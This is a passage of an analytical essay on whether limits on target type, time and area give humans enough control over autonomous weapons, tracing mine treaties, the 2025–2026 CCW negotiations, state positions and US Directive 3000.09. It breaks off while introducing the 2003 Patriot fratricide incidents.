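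They also distinguish the type of target from the narrowness of its profile. An army may intend to hit only tanks but use a profile so loose, based on heat and weight for instance, that it also matches a bulldozer. Adding speed, electromagnetic signals or image recognition can narrow the profile. Planners can also program a list of places that the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, but the list covers only the places they know about and would miss a school that moved into a warehouse after they made it.

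However narrow its target profile, the weapon reacts to measurements that an enemy can imitate with a decoy. Identifying the target as a tank also doesn't show who is standing beside it.

Machine learning makes r itself harder to estimate. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (ICRC, 2019) defines reliability as how often a system fails and predictability as how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A user may be able to predict the process by which the system works or the outcome of using it. The ICRC says that limits on the task, time, area and surroundings can make outcomes more predictable "to some extent". They do not make the process more predictable. If nobody can say what an image recognizer will mistake for a tank, a crew may count every civilian vehicle in the valley and still not know how many match the profile.

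### Three kinds of control measure

These gaps are one reason Boulanin and colleagues did not rely on any single limit. Their study followed a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through realistic fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the surroundings, the target profile and the weapon's technical features, and considered what control each case required.

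The participants disagreed about why control was necessary. Some thought that better technology could one day do much of the work, so that the user would need less control during an attack. Others thought that IHL requires people to make the judgements however good the technology becomes. Both groups nevertheless accepted three kinds of control as a minimum:

- controls on the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target, the time and area of operation, the weapon's effects and a mechanism that shuts it down if something fails;
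- controls on the environment, such as choosing places without civilians or keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones;
- controls through human–machine interaction, which let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

Most limits set in advance are of the first kind, controls on the weapon's parameters. Boulanin and colleagues found it "difficult to see how controls on weapon parameters alone will suffice" in the changing and complex situations of most combat, and concluded that any scenario would probably need all three kinds. But elsewhere they allowed that a weapon directed only at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if its parameters and surroundings made the user certain enough that no protected people or objects were at risk. This exception matters for a crew that cannot contact its weapon, but the crew would still depend on the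 surroundings as well as on the limits on time and area.

Based on its scenarios, the study rejects a single formula for all weapons, because one control can partly make up for the lack of another. The longer a weapon operates, the narrower its target profile and area need to be. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the user has to rely more on restrictions set beforehand. The study does not specify how much of one control makes up for a given lack of another, and it sets no maximum time or area. Its conclusions are the authors' own and rest on expert judgement about invented cases, not on weapon tests.

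Who sets a limit, and when, also matters. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. For example, the Harpy's designers gave it nine hours of endurance without any particular location in mind. That limits how long it can search, but it does not reflect what the crew think about how long their information will stay accurate.

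### What armed forces do now

Armed forces already use many of these limits, mostly on defensive weapons such as the guns that protect ships from missiles and the active protection systems that intercept anti-tank rockets fired at a vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues explain that these weapons typically act by themselves when a person would be too slow to identify and hit the target.

The ICRC describes the constraints that seem to make effective control of these weapons possible. The weapons have one task, defending against incoming projectiles, and their targets are mainly objects. Their users restrict the area and time in which they operate autonomously, and have a procedure for switching them off. The ICRC does not mention a cap on the number of engagements, and a low cap would make little sense for a ship facing a salvo of missiles.

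Such a weapon can run for a long time (a large T in the model) with little risk of mistaking a civilian object for its target (a tiny r), because few civilian objects approach a warship the way a missile does. The profile offers less protection to bystanders. An interceptor that stops a rocket in a city street may injure someone walking beside the vehicle. The operator of an active protection system can turn it off when the surroundings make it unsuitable.

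Air-defence units also use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while the weapon is active. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where armed forces take measures to keep them out, and many of these weapons are fixed in place.

Practice is stricter still for weapons that might shoot at people. Sentry guns, which guard borders and facilities, can detect and track a person automatically, but a human operator decides whether to fire. Most loitering munitions also have some supervision, either through their own sensors and radio links or through separate surveillance of the area. Mines have no direct human supervision, and neither does the Harpy as Watts and Bode describe it. This contradicts Boulanin and colleagues, who count mines as autonomous weapons but state that all existing autonomous weapons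 operate under direct human supervision.

Defensive guns show that armed forces can work within narrow limits, but they provide little evidence of what limits achieve on their own. People supervise these guns, which often have empty sea or sky around them, so it is hard to know how much of their safety comes from the limits. Conditions may also become less favourable, since the ICRC reports growing military interest in swarms, a broader range of targets and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

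### Mines and cluster munitions

Mines are a better historical test, because nobody supervises a mine after laying it. An anti-personnel mine has a broad target profile, since anyone who steps on it can set it off.

Governments tried for most of the twentieth century to make mines acceptable by limiting them. In 1907 they agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea. According to the ICRC, some required mines to become harmless if the user lost control of them, and another restricted where and why a navy could lay them.

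The CCW's first protocol on mines, from 1980, combined limits on area and time for remotely delivered mines (text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984). A force could use these mines only in an area that was a military objective or contained some. It also had to be able to record their location accurately or fit each mine with a mechanism to neutralize or destroy it when the force expected it to stop serving a military purpose. The force that laid the mine therefore decided how long the time limit was. The ICRC's proposed backup for unsupervised autonomous weapons has the same weakness because it depends on the same condition.

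*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) replaced the open wording with figures for anti-personnel mines. Its Technical Annex requires at least 90% of activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. These figures apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, and to others that a force leaves outside fenced, marked and guarded areas. If a force scattered 10,000 mines that met the standard, up to 1,000 could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days.

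*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), mentions other measures in the protocol besides timers: records of where mines lie, warning signs, enough metal in each mine for standard equipment to detect it, and a duty on governments to clear mines from territory they control.

Most states decided that this was still not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. According to the treaty's preamble, reproduced in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, these mines killed or maimed hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians, and caused harm for years after they were laid. Boulanin and colleagues judge that fences and warning signs ultimately failed to reduce the risk to civilians.

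Most states gave up on the new time limits for mines before the limits bound anyone, so the dates do not support the conclusion that governments tried strict limits and found that they did not work. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, a record of the treaty's status, gives 3 December 1998 as the date the amended protocol entered into force. The mine ban had opened for signature exactly a year earlier. Much of the harm that lasted for years must have come from mines that would have failed the 120-day standard.

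The ban still shows a weakness in time limits. A timer that never failed would have spared people who walked into a minefield years after a war, but not a child who stepped on a mine the day after soldiers laid it. Similarly, if an autonomous weapon cannot tell its target from a civilian, a shorter search only gives it fewer chances to make that mistake.

The comparison with newer weapons is limited because an anti-personnel mine reacts to almost anyone for weeks or longer, whereas a loitering munition may search for one type of radar for a few hours. The ban on anti-personnel mines also left anti-vehicle mines lawful, although they too explode without a human decision. States therefore distinguished between mines by their targets, which makes the ban a better precedent for the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people than for a prohibition on all autonomous weapons.

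Limits have already persuaded governments to allow some cluster munitions, which release smaller explosive submunitions over an area. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most of them, but it exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. The ICRC cites legal commentators who take "object" to mean vehicles and equipment, not people.

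The governments that drafted this exemption accepted weapons that find their own targets after release, relying on the combination of a cap on numbers, a restriction on targets and a means of making duds safe. Such submunitions typically search the ground only for moments as they fall, so the exemption is a much better precedent for a brief search for vehicles than for a weapon that patrols for hours.

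## What governments agreed in the CCW talks, and how they read it

In the CCW talks, governments have agreed that limits on targets, time and area can help people control autonomous weapons. They have not agreed that every state must set such limits, or that a person who has set them has done enough.

The eleven guiding principles that the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed in 2019 allow human involvement to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, provided that it ensures compliance with the law. The group's 2023 report says that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The 2019 principles contain no such limits. The report presents these limits as ways of complying with international law and does not call them a form of human control.

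Later drafts tied the limits to control. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. To make control a condition of lawful use, governments had to decide what counted as control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that in 2025 the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. Because the draft said "context-appropriate", governments could put off a general answer. A government could hold that limits set in advance are enough for a ship's anti-missile gun but not for a weapon that searches a town.

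### The wording of the December 2025 draft

The Group's working draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer includes the ban on weapons without such control. Its third section has two paragraphs on control, which the experts had accepted only provisionally. Under paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to make the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 begins "States should ensure such context-appropriate human judgement and control through, inter alia" and lists five lettered measures.

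The limits are in paragraph 7B, under which states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale here covers target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

So a time limit helps people anticipate and control effects. Controlling effects is one way to ensure human judgement and control, which in turn serve compliance with the law. The draft treats limits as a means to control, rather than as its definition. A means can fail, so a state could not prove that a person controls a weapon merely by showing that its search area and running time are limited. "Inter alia" ("among other things") leaves the list open, so control may require more than the five measures, but the phrase does not settle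 whether a state may leave one of them out.

The experts used the verb "should" for the limits. This weaker wording was evidently a choice, since elsewhere in the same draft they prohibited certain uses outright and wrote that states "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective procedures for investigating incidents.

Paragraph 2 of the same section partly makes up for this by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Suppose a crew could foresee what its weapon would hit over 20 minutes but not over six hours. Launching it without a short time limit would then break the prohibition, even though paragraph 7 only recommends such limits. A crew hunting warships on an empty sea might lawfully allow much longer. This reasoning is close to the ICRC's argument that limits matter because nobody could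 judge the possible strikes without them.

The other four measures affect how much a limit is worth:

- Paragraph 7A calls for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It sets no time for this assessment, so a commander could make it before launch.
- Under 7C, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise a weapon could extend its own search area and the limit would mean little.
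- Paragraph 7D asks that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall satisfies this measure if it can disable itself.
- Paragraph 7E would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

None of the five requires anyone to watch the weapon while it operates. "Military objects" is an odd term, since the usual IHL term is "military *objectives*". The ICRC later cited 7E as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would allow strikes on radars but not on requisitioned trucks. A government that wanted to strike the trucks could have read "military objects" as including them.

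Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the Chair's December draft also moved the standard of human judgement and control from the section on existing IHL to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects. Governments that deny this could cite the move as a sign that the standard is a policy and not yet law.

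### Why setting the target parameters does not make a weapon less autonomous

The December draft characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a system still fits this description if an operator sets the parameters of the targets. Under this wording, a government could not claim that defining a weapon's targets in advance makes it non-autonomous and therefore exempt from rules on autonomous weapons.

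According to Reaching Critical Will, the Chair added the second point because some feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. A Harpy's crew specifies the radio frequencies before launch, so its government could argue that the crew has already identified the target and the weapon merely finds it.

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report records that delegations asked the Chair what "specific group of targets" meant. His answer is in a transcript of the last day's talks. The United Nations produces these transcripts with automatic speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. "LAWS" regularly appears in them as "laws", and quotations from the debates may contain smaller errors too.

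The Chair said the expression refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. He contrasted this with a category or class of targets within which the system determines which objects to engage. A weapon that selects targets within such a category still meets the definition. The contrast implies that a weapon sent against a group its users have identified may not meet it.

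If a drone operator sees three radar vehicles parked together and the crew sends a weapon against those three, the crew has determined the group. If the crew instead sends the weapon to find any radar of that type in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, even if the search is limited to one square kilometre and ten minutes. Those limits reduce the number of objects the weapon may find, but the crew has still specified only a type of target and has not identified particular objects.

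The line could be hard to apply once the formation moves. If the weapon recognizes radar vehicles in general and a fourth one joins the convoy, it may strike a vehicle that nobody in the crew has seen.

The definition also depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or main function, so a manufacturer cannot exclude a weapon by describing its autonomous mode as a backup. A weapon that meets the definition can still be lawful, but its users are subject to the rules on autonomous weapons, including those on control.

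### Is one judgement before launch enough?

The Group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Delegations had a draft report dated 7 July and alternative wordings that the Chair had circulated on 11 August, as he explained at the opening meeting (United Nations, 2026, transcript).

In his August wording, the paragraph on control changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". It also said that people exercise such control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. The United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on these paragraphs records objections from opposite sides.

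Norway read the sentence as suggesting that "a pre-activation determination is enough". It accepted that this can sometimes be true, but thought the sentence left out the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Pakistan objected to the word "provided", which could let the judgement substitute for control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith before an attack that the weapon would comply with the law, even if the state could not constrain what the weapon did next.

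Ireland had proposed that people should also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore answered that this seemed to demand constant control, which contradicts autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no operator could intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, but that whenever the law calls for a judgement, people must be able to apply it to the system at that moment. This seems to answer Singapore's example. A gun crew that has judged the sky clear of civilian aircraft probably has nothing to reconsider in the four seconds before a missile arrives, but the crew of a weapon that searches for nine hours may have a great deal. On Norway's reading, a time limit can make up for the lack of a radio link only if the time is too short for the crew's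 judgement to go out of date.

Israel criticized the same sentence as too strict, because the word "determine" might require a human decision in each use. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. It proposed that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL". Under that wording, only the outcome would matter, and no commander would have to judge a particular attack. The ICRC, by contrast, requires a commander to judge every strike the weapon might carry out.

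The transcript reports the American position only through Pakistan, which recalled a United States proposal that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed the proposal but disagreed about what giving effect to a judgement requires. It wanted people to have the capacity to act, arguing that if care and diligence were enough, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

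A commander who checks recent drone footage, draws a small search area and sets a short timer has taken care. If refugees then drive into the area and nobody can reach the weapon, the commander cannot spare them. The dispute is over whether the commander still controls the weapon.

Nobody quoted here argued that the law requires constant direct control. The ICRC told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and the proposals from Ireland and Norway expressly disclaimed constant control. States still disagreed about the wording. Israel disliked "human judgment and control" because it thought joining the two terms in one phrase suggested continuous human control over the system's operation. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it would suggest that a machine could control itself, and pointed out that humans are the ones who limit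 the area and duration and set the target profile.

### A list of duties or a list of options

Governments disagreed just as much about the measures themselves. The ICRC insisted that "they are all required", although their details will vary from case to case. It pointed out that the draft already left states a lot of freedom, because it set no maximum area or time and some measures required only that users be able to restrict a weapon in certain ways, not that they always do so.

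Canada replied that the measures were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools for specific circumstances and wanted the list introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". Israel said South Korea and the United States shared its understanding. Bangladesh warned that permissive wording could turn "essential safeguards into options".

The opening words of the list in the Chair's August draft made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Norway praised them for this. Pakistan wanted a mandatory list but was willing to accept the wording: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

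The Chair described the same difficulty with verbs when he introduced a revised draft later that week (United Nations, 2026). He had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things, because he could find no verb that suited everyone. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He defended part of the paragraph on measures as essentially the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational.

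Two limits became weaker as the drafts changed. The ICRC addressed one of them in its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and urged governments to preserve the detailed measures on control. But the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked governments to restore that restriction. It also asked for a ban on weapons that target people. It feared that without additions like these, the text would merely restate IHL.

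The July draft still included a cap on engagements, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows, but the Chair's August wording left it out. The remaining reference to the "scale of operation" arguably covered it, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the explicit cap back. Norway's reason went beyond limiting damage. It argued that a weapon's results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended before activation if the weapon needs some kind of reauthorization after a certain number of strikes. A cap used this way returns the decision to a person partway through the operation. If nobody can contact the weapon, the cap can only set the point at which it stops.

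### What the adopted report kept and lost

Ambassador in den Bosch dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of 5 September. Both can be right, because on that Friday he recommended that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its official end.

A week later he presented the report to a committee preparing the Review Conference. In the United Nations transcript, he lists a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, a specification of how people exercise them, and "relevant measures in this regard". His list keeps the reversed word order. It applies the word "requirement" to control and judgement but does not make each measure compulsory.

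A statement Türkiye made a few hours before the adoption points the same way. Türkiye listed six paragraphs that contain the word "must", including paragraph 32, which in the July draft prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It did not list paragraph 36, which contains measures on control. Türkiye said its list was incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the measures lack a "must". But it fits the December draft, which firmly prohibited weapons with unforeseeable effects and only recommended the particular limits.

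Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames changes that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on. Austria also complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

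Dropping the requirement for predictability and reliability affects the limits most, because a small search area helps little if nobody knows what the sensor mistakes for a tank. The July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, which would have given crews some basis for choosing their limits. The Chair says the adopted measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That may achieve much of the same purpose, but it leaves out the properties that would make such an understanding possible.

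Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text no longer covers all of international law, only IHL. The Chair's summary uses a broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States proposed similar words during the week, Norway understood them to include human rights law where it applies in war. Governments may therefore disagree about which law the control is supposed to uphold. Neither account mentions what happened to the cap on engagements or the ICRC's request to restrict targets.

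### Opposite readings of the same text

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye put on record that it understood paragraph 36(d) as still allowing a weapon to navigate, protect itself and perform other functions autonomously "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It also said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

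Türkiye's reading of 36(d) seems sound, because the earlier drafts of this measure restricted changes to a weapon's mission parameters, and a weapon that acts within its parameters does not change them. A difficulty arises if the person also authorizes changes in advance. The Chair's August wording would have prevented the system from modifying its parameters unless a human executed "or authorized" the change. A commander might let a weapon search 10 square kilometres and authorize it to extend the search to 50 if it finds nothing. The larger area could be seen as a new limit that the machine has set for itself, or as the limit that applied from the start. If the limit was always 50, the commander has to judge the possible strikes across all 50 before launch. Advance permission to change a limit is acceptable only if the commander's judgement covers everything the permission allows.

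Israel wanted to narrow the measure further, so that it forbade only modifications that would violate IHL, because lawful updates may occur within predefined constraints without a human taking part at the time. That would remove a safeguard. People can check whether someone authorized a larger search area, but deciding whether that area was lawful requires the judgement that the measure was meant to leave to people.

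Russia also joined the consensus, and its position left states even more freedom. At the preparatory meeting, it called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. On this view, a time limit is one method that a state may choose. If a state sets no time limit, another government could object only that a particular attack broke existing law. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States also opposed new legally binding instruments because it considered existing law sufficient.

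Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, also found support for her position in the report. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), an article in German, quotes her as saying that the report affirms the need for substantial human control, which she called the decisive point. She accused several states, including Russia and the United States, of trying to gradually weaken the text.

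Türkiye and van Rooijen both accept the report, but she takes it to support substantial human control, while Türkiye denies that it creates any new standard. Governments adopted the report by consensus, so they could attach their own understandings to words that none of them had blocked. Citing the report as an agreement that limits set in advance amount to control would be a mistake. So would citing it as a rejection of such limits, because the drafts behind it list them among the ways people exercise control.

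### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Seventh Review Conference start those negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November.

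Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", the conference's president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments settled for "develop", according to that report, or "elaborate", according to AP's. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported, but Stop Killer Robots called the Group's new two-year mandate "watered-down".

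How much the limits constrain a commander will depend on their wording as well as their legal form. A binding protocol saying that states "should" limit duration would leave a commander almost as free as a non-binding declaration would. A protocol that made limits compulsory but gave no figures would require the commander to set a limit but leave its length open. The CCW's rules on mines show that governments can agree on figures, but a single figure for every autonomous weapon would be too strict at sea or too loose near a town. The experts might instead require each commander to set a limit and record the reasons for it, which would at least let an investigator check whether anyone had made the judgement.

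Governments will also have to settle what happens after launch. The president expected it to become clearer over the next two years which weapons IHL can prohibit and which it can only regulate. That distinction is hard to apply to a weapon that stays within its permitted area and time but that nobody can call back when the area fills with civilians. Norway's wording would require people to be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law calls for one, while Israel's would require only that the weapon's use comply with the law.

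## Whether limits suffice when no one can watch or stop the weapon

Suppose an enemy jams the radio link to a loitering munition ten minutes into a one-hour search. The weapon can keep searching, using the area, time limit and target profile its crew set. If refugees enter the area during the remaining 50 minutes, the crew can no longer steer the weapon away from them, and the limits set in advance are the only control the crew still has.

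In 2019 the ICRC said that operators supervising an autonomous system need awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls. Jamming removes the means of intervening, and often the awareness too if the operator relies on the weapon's own camera. Watts and Bode describe the Harpy as a weapon that its crew does not immediately supervise, even without jamming.

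Armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that work without a link to an operator, since an enemy can jam the link. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and reportedly uses AI to find, select and strike targets by itself. In Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields that June, operators chose the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. A lost link matters less in the Ukrainian case because a person had already chosen what to hit.

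### What American policy requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The central standard of the current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

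The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Tan cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. Since the standard concerns judgment, a commander could arguably meet it entirely before launch. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the first edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision to strike. The same is true of the 2023 edition.

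The directive does include limits on time and area. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

The rule applies only when the weapon cannot finish within its limits. Without a link, it would then have to stop, because it could not get that input. A munition that has lost its link with 50 minutes left on its timer is still within its limits, and the directive has no separate rule requiring it to stop. The directive mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure". It also sets no maximum time or area, so the limits are as tight or as loose as the commander intends.

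The department does treat supervision as a reason for lighter scrutiny. A lethal autonomous weapon that nobody supervises needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review because of an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects are exempt from this review. To count as supervised, a weapon must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

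For weapons that use AI, the directive also incorporates a principle that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". That requirement would be hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can reach, unless an automatic shut-off counts. Even then, it would not help the refugees, because a munition that strikes a radar beside them is behaving as its designers intended, and the mistake is in what the crew believed about the area.

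This policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September, but there was no public report of a new edition by early December. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article on NDTV, describes a separate revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text foresees AI starting actions "with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

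### A shell, a torpedo and a loitering munition

Defenders of unsupervised weapons can point out that commanders have long used weapons they could not recall. Gunners cannot call back an artillery shell, yet few people would say they therefore lack control over their fire. Anyone who argues that a Harpy is outside human control needs a reason beyond the fact that it cannot be recalled.

The comparison depends on how old the crew's information is at impact and how specifically the crew chose the target. A shell may fly for about a minute towards a place someone chose. A homing torpedo may run for 20 minutes towards a particular warship before its seeker takes over. A loitering munition may search for hours, and its crew has chosen only a type of target.

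Suppose that an event that would change the crew's judgement happens once every two hours on average, and is equally likely in any minute. The table gives the chance that one has happened before impact. The rate, the flight times of the shell and torpedo, and the ten-minute limit are illustrative.

| Weapon | What the crew chose | Time from launch to impact | Chance that the facts have changed | Status under Directive 3000.09 |
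|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | A place | 1 minute | 0.8% | Not covered |
| Homing torpedo | A particular ship | 20 minutes | 15% | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition with a short limit | A type of radar in an area | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 8% | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition without one | A type of radar in an area | Up to 9 hours | Up to 99% | Autonomous |

The last column applies the directive's definitions, which do not name these weapons. The directive excludes unguided munitions. It classes a homing munition as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only operator-selected targets when it switches on. Choosing a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting a target.

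On time alone, the defenders have a good case for some loitering munitions. A ten-minute search leaves less time for circumstances to change than the long torpedo runs that navies have accepted for decades. That precedent does not support a nine-hour search.

The torpedo example is also weaker evidence on the choice of target. A submarine crew that fires at a warship it has identified has judged that particular ship, and tries to arrange the shot so that the seeker will find nothing else, while a crew that sends a weapon to look for any radar has judged only a category of target. Judging the category may be enough where everything matching the profile is a lawful target with no civilians nearby, but the torpedo example does not show this because its crew chose a specific ship.

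Tan describes an attack that would move from one kind of choice to the other mid-flight. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan is unsure whether the swarm should then search for individual tanks, even within the original area, because doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgement about the formation.

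The scattered tanks are still military objectives by nature, so the greater danger is to whoever is near them. A tank that was in an open field when the brigade approved the attack may now stand against the wall of a farmhouse with a family inside. The drones could stay within their time and area limits and still carry out a disproportionate strike. Planners could reduce this risk by instructing the drones to attack only while the tanks remain in formation, but that works only if someone foresees that the tanks might scatter and the sensors can detect when they have.

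### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or the expected civilian harm excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards a version of this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Under that version, each party to the conflict must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

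The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply when nobody is watching. On a narrow reading, nothing becomes apparent to a crew that cannot see the target area, so the duty never arises. A force could then avoid the duty by using weapons that send back no information.

The rest of Article 57 makes that reading hard to accept. It requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Before launch, commanders therefore have to justify using a weapon that nobody can watch or stop. If the enemy was jamming every link, the duty to cancel may require very little of the crew, and more depends on whether the commander should have attacked. A commander who expects jamming has to set limits strict enough for an unsupervised attack, even if an operator later watches the whole flight.

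The ICRC also cites a warning from an International Law Association study group that sweeping classification in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". The warning applies less strongly to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, than to a hotel that temporarily houses troops.

In 2019 the ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements". It now asks for them only "to the maximum extent feasible", so some weapons could rely on self-destruction or self-neutralization instead. But a self-destruct mechanism responds to a condition that somebody set in advance, such as the end of an hour, so it is another limit rather than a form of supervision. If refugees arrive 20 minutes into that hour, they remain exposed to the weapon for the other 40.

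Engineers could set the mechanism to activate as soon as the link fails. This would protect the refugees better, but it would also let the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. If the weapon destroys itself by exploding, the crew must also consider what will be underneath it.

### How good supervision is in practice

The case against relying on limits assumes that a supervisor would do better. The ICRC, which wants supervision, warned in 2019 that supervision is "not a panacea". Operators may lack awareness of the situation. They may also show automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. And they may feel a "moral buffer", a sense of distance from an act when a machine stands between them and its consequences.

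Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this can happen with trained crews. Both involved the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

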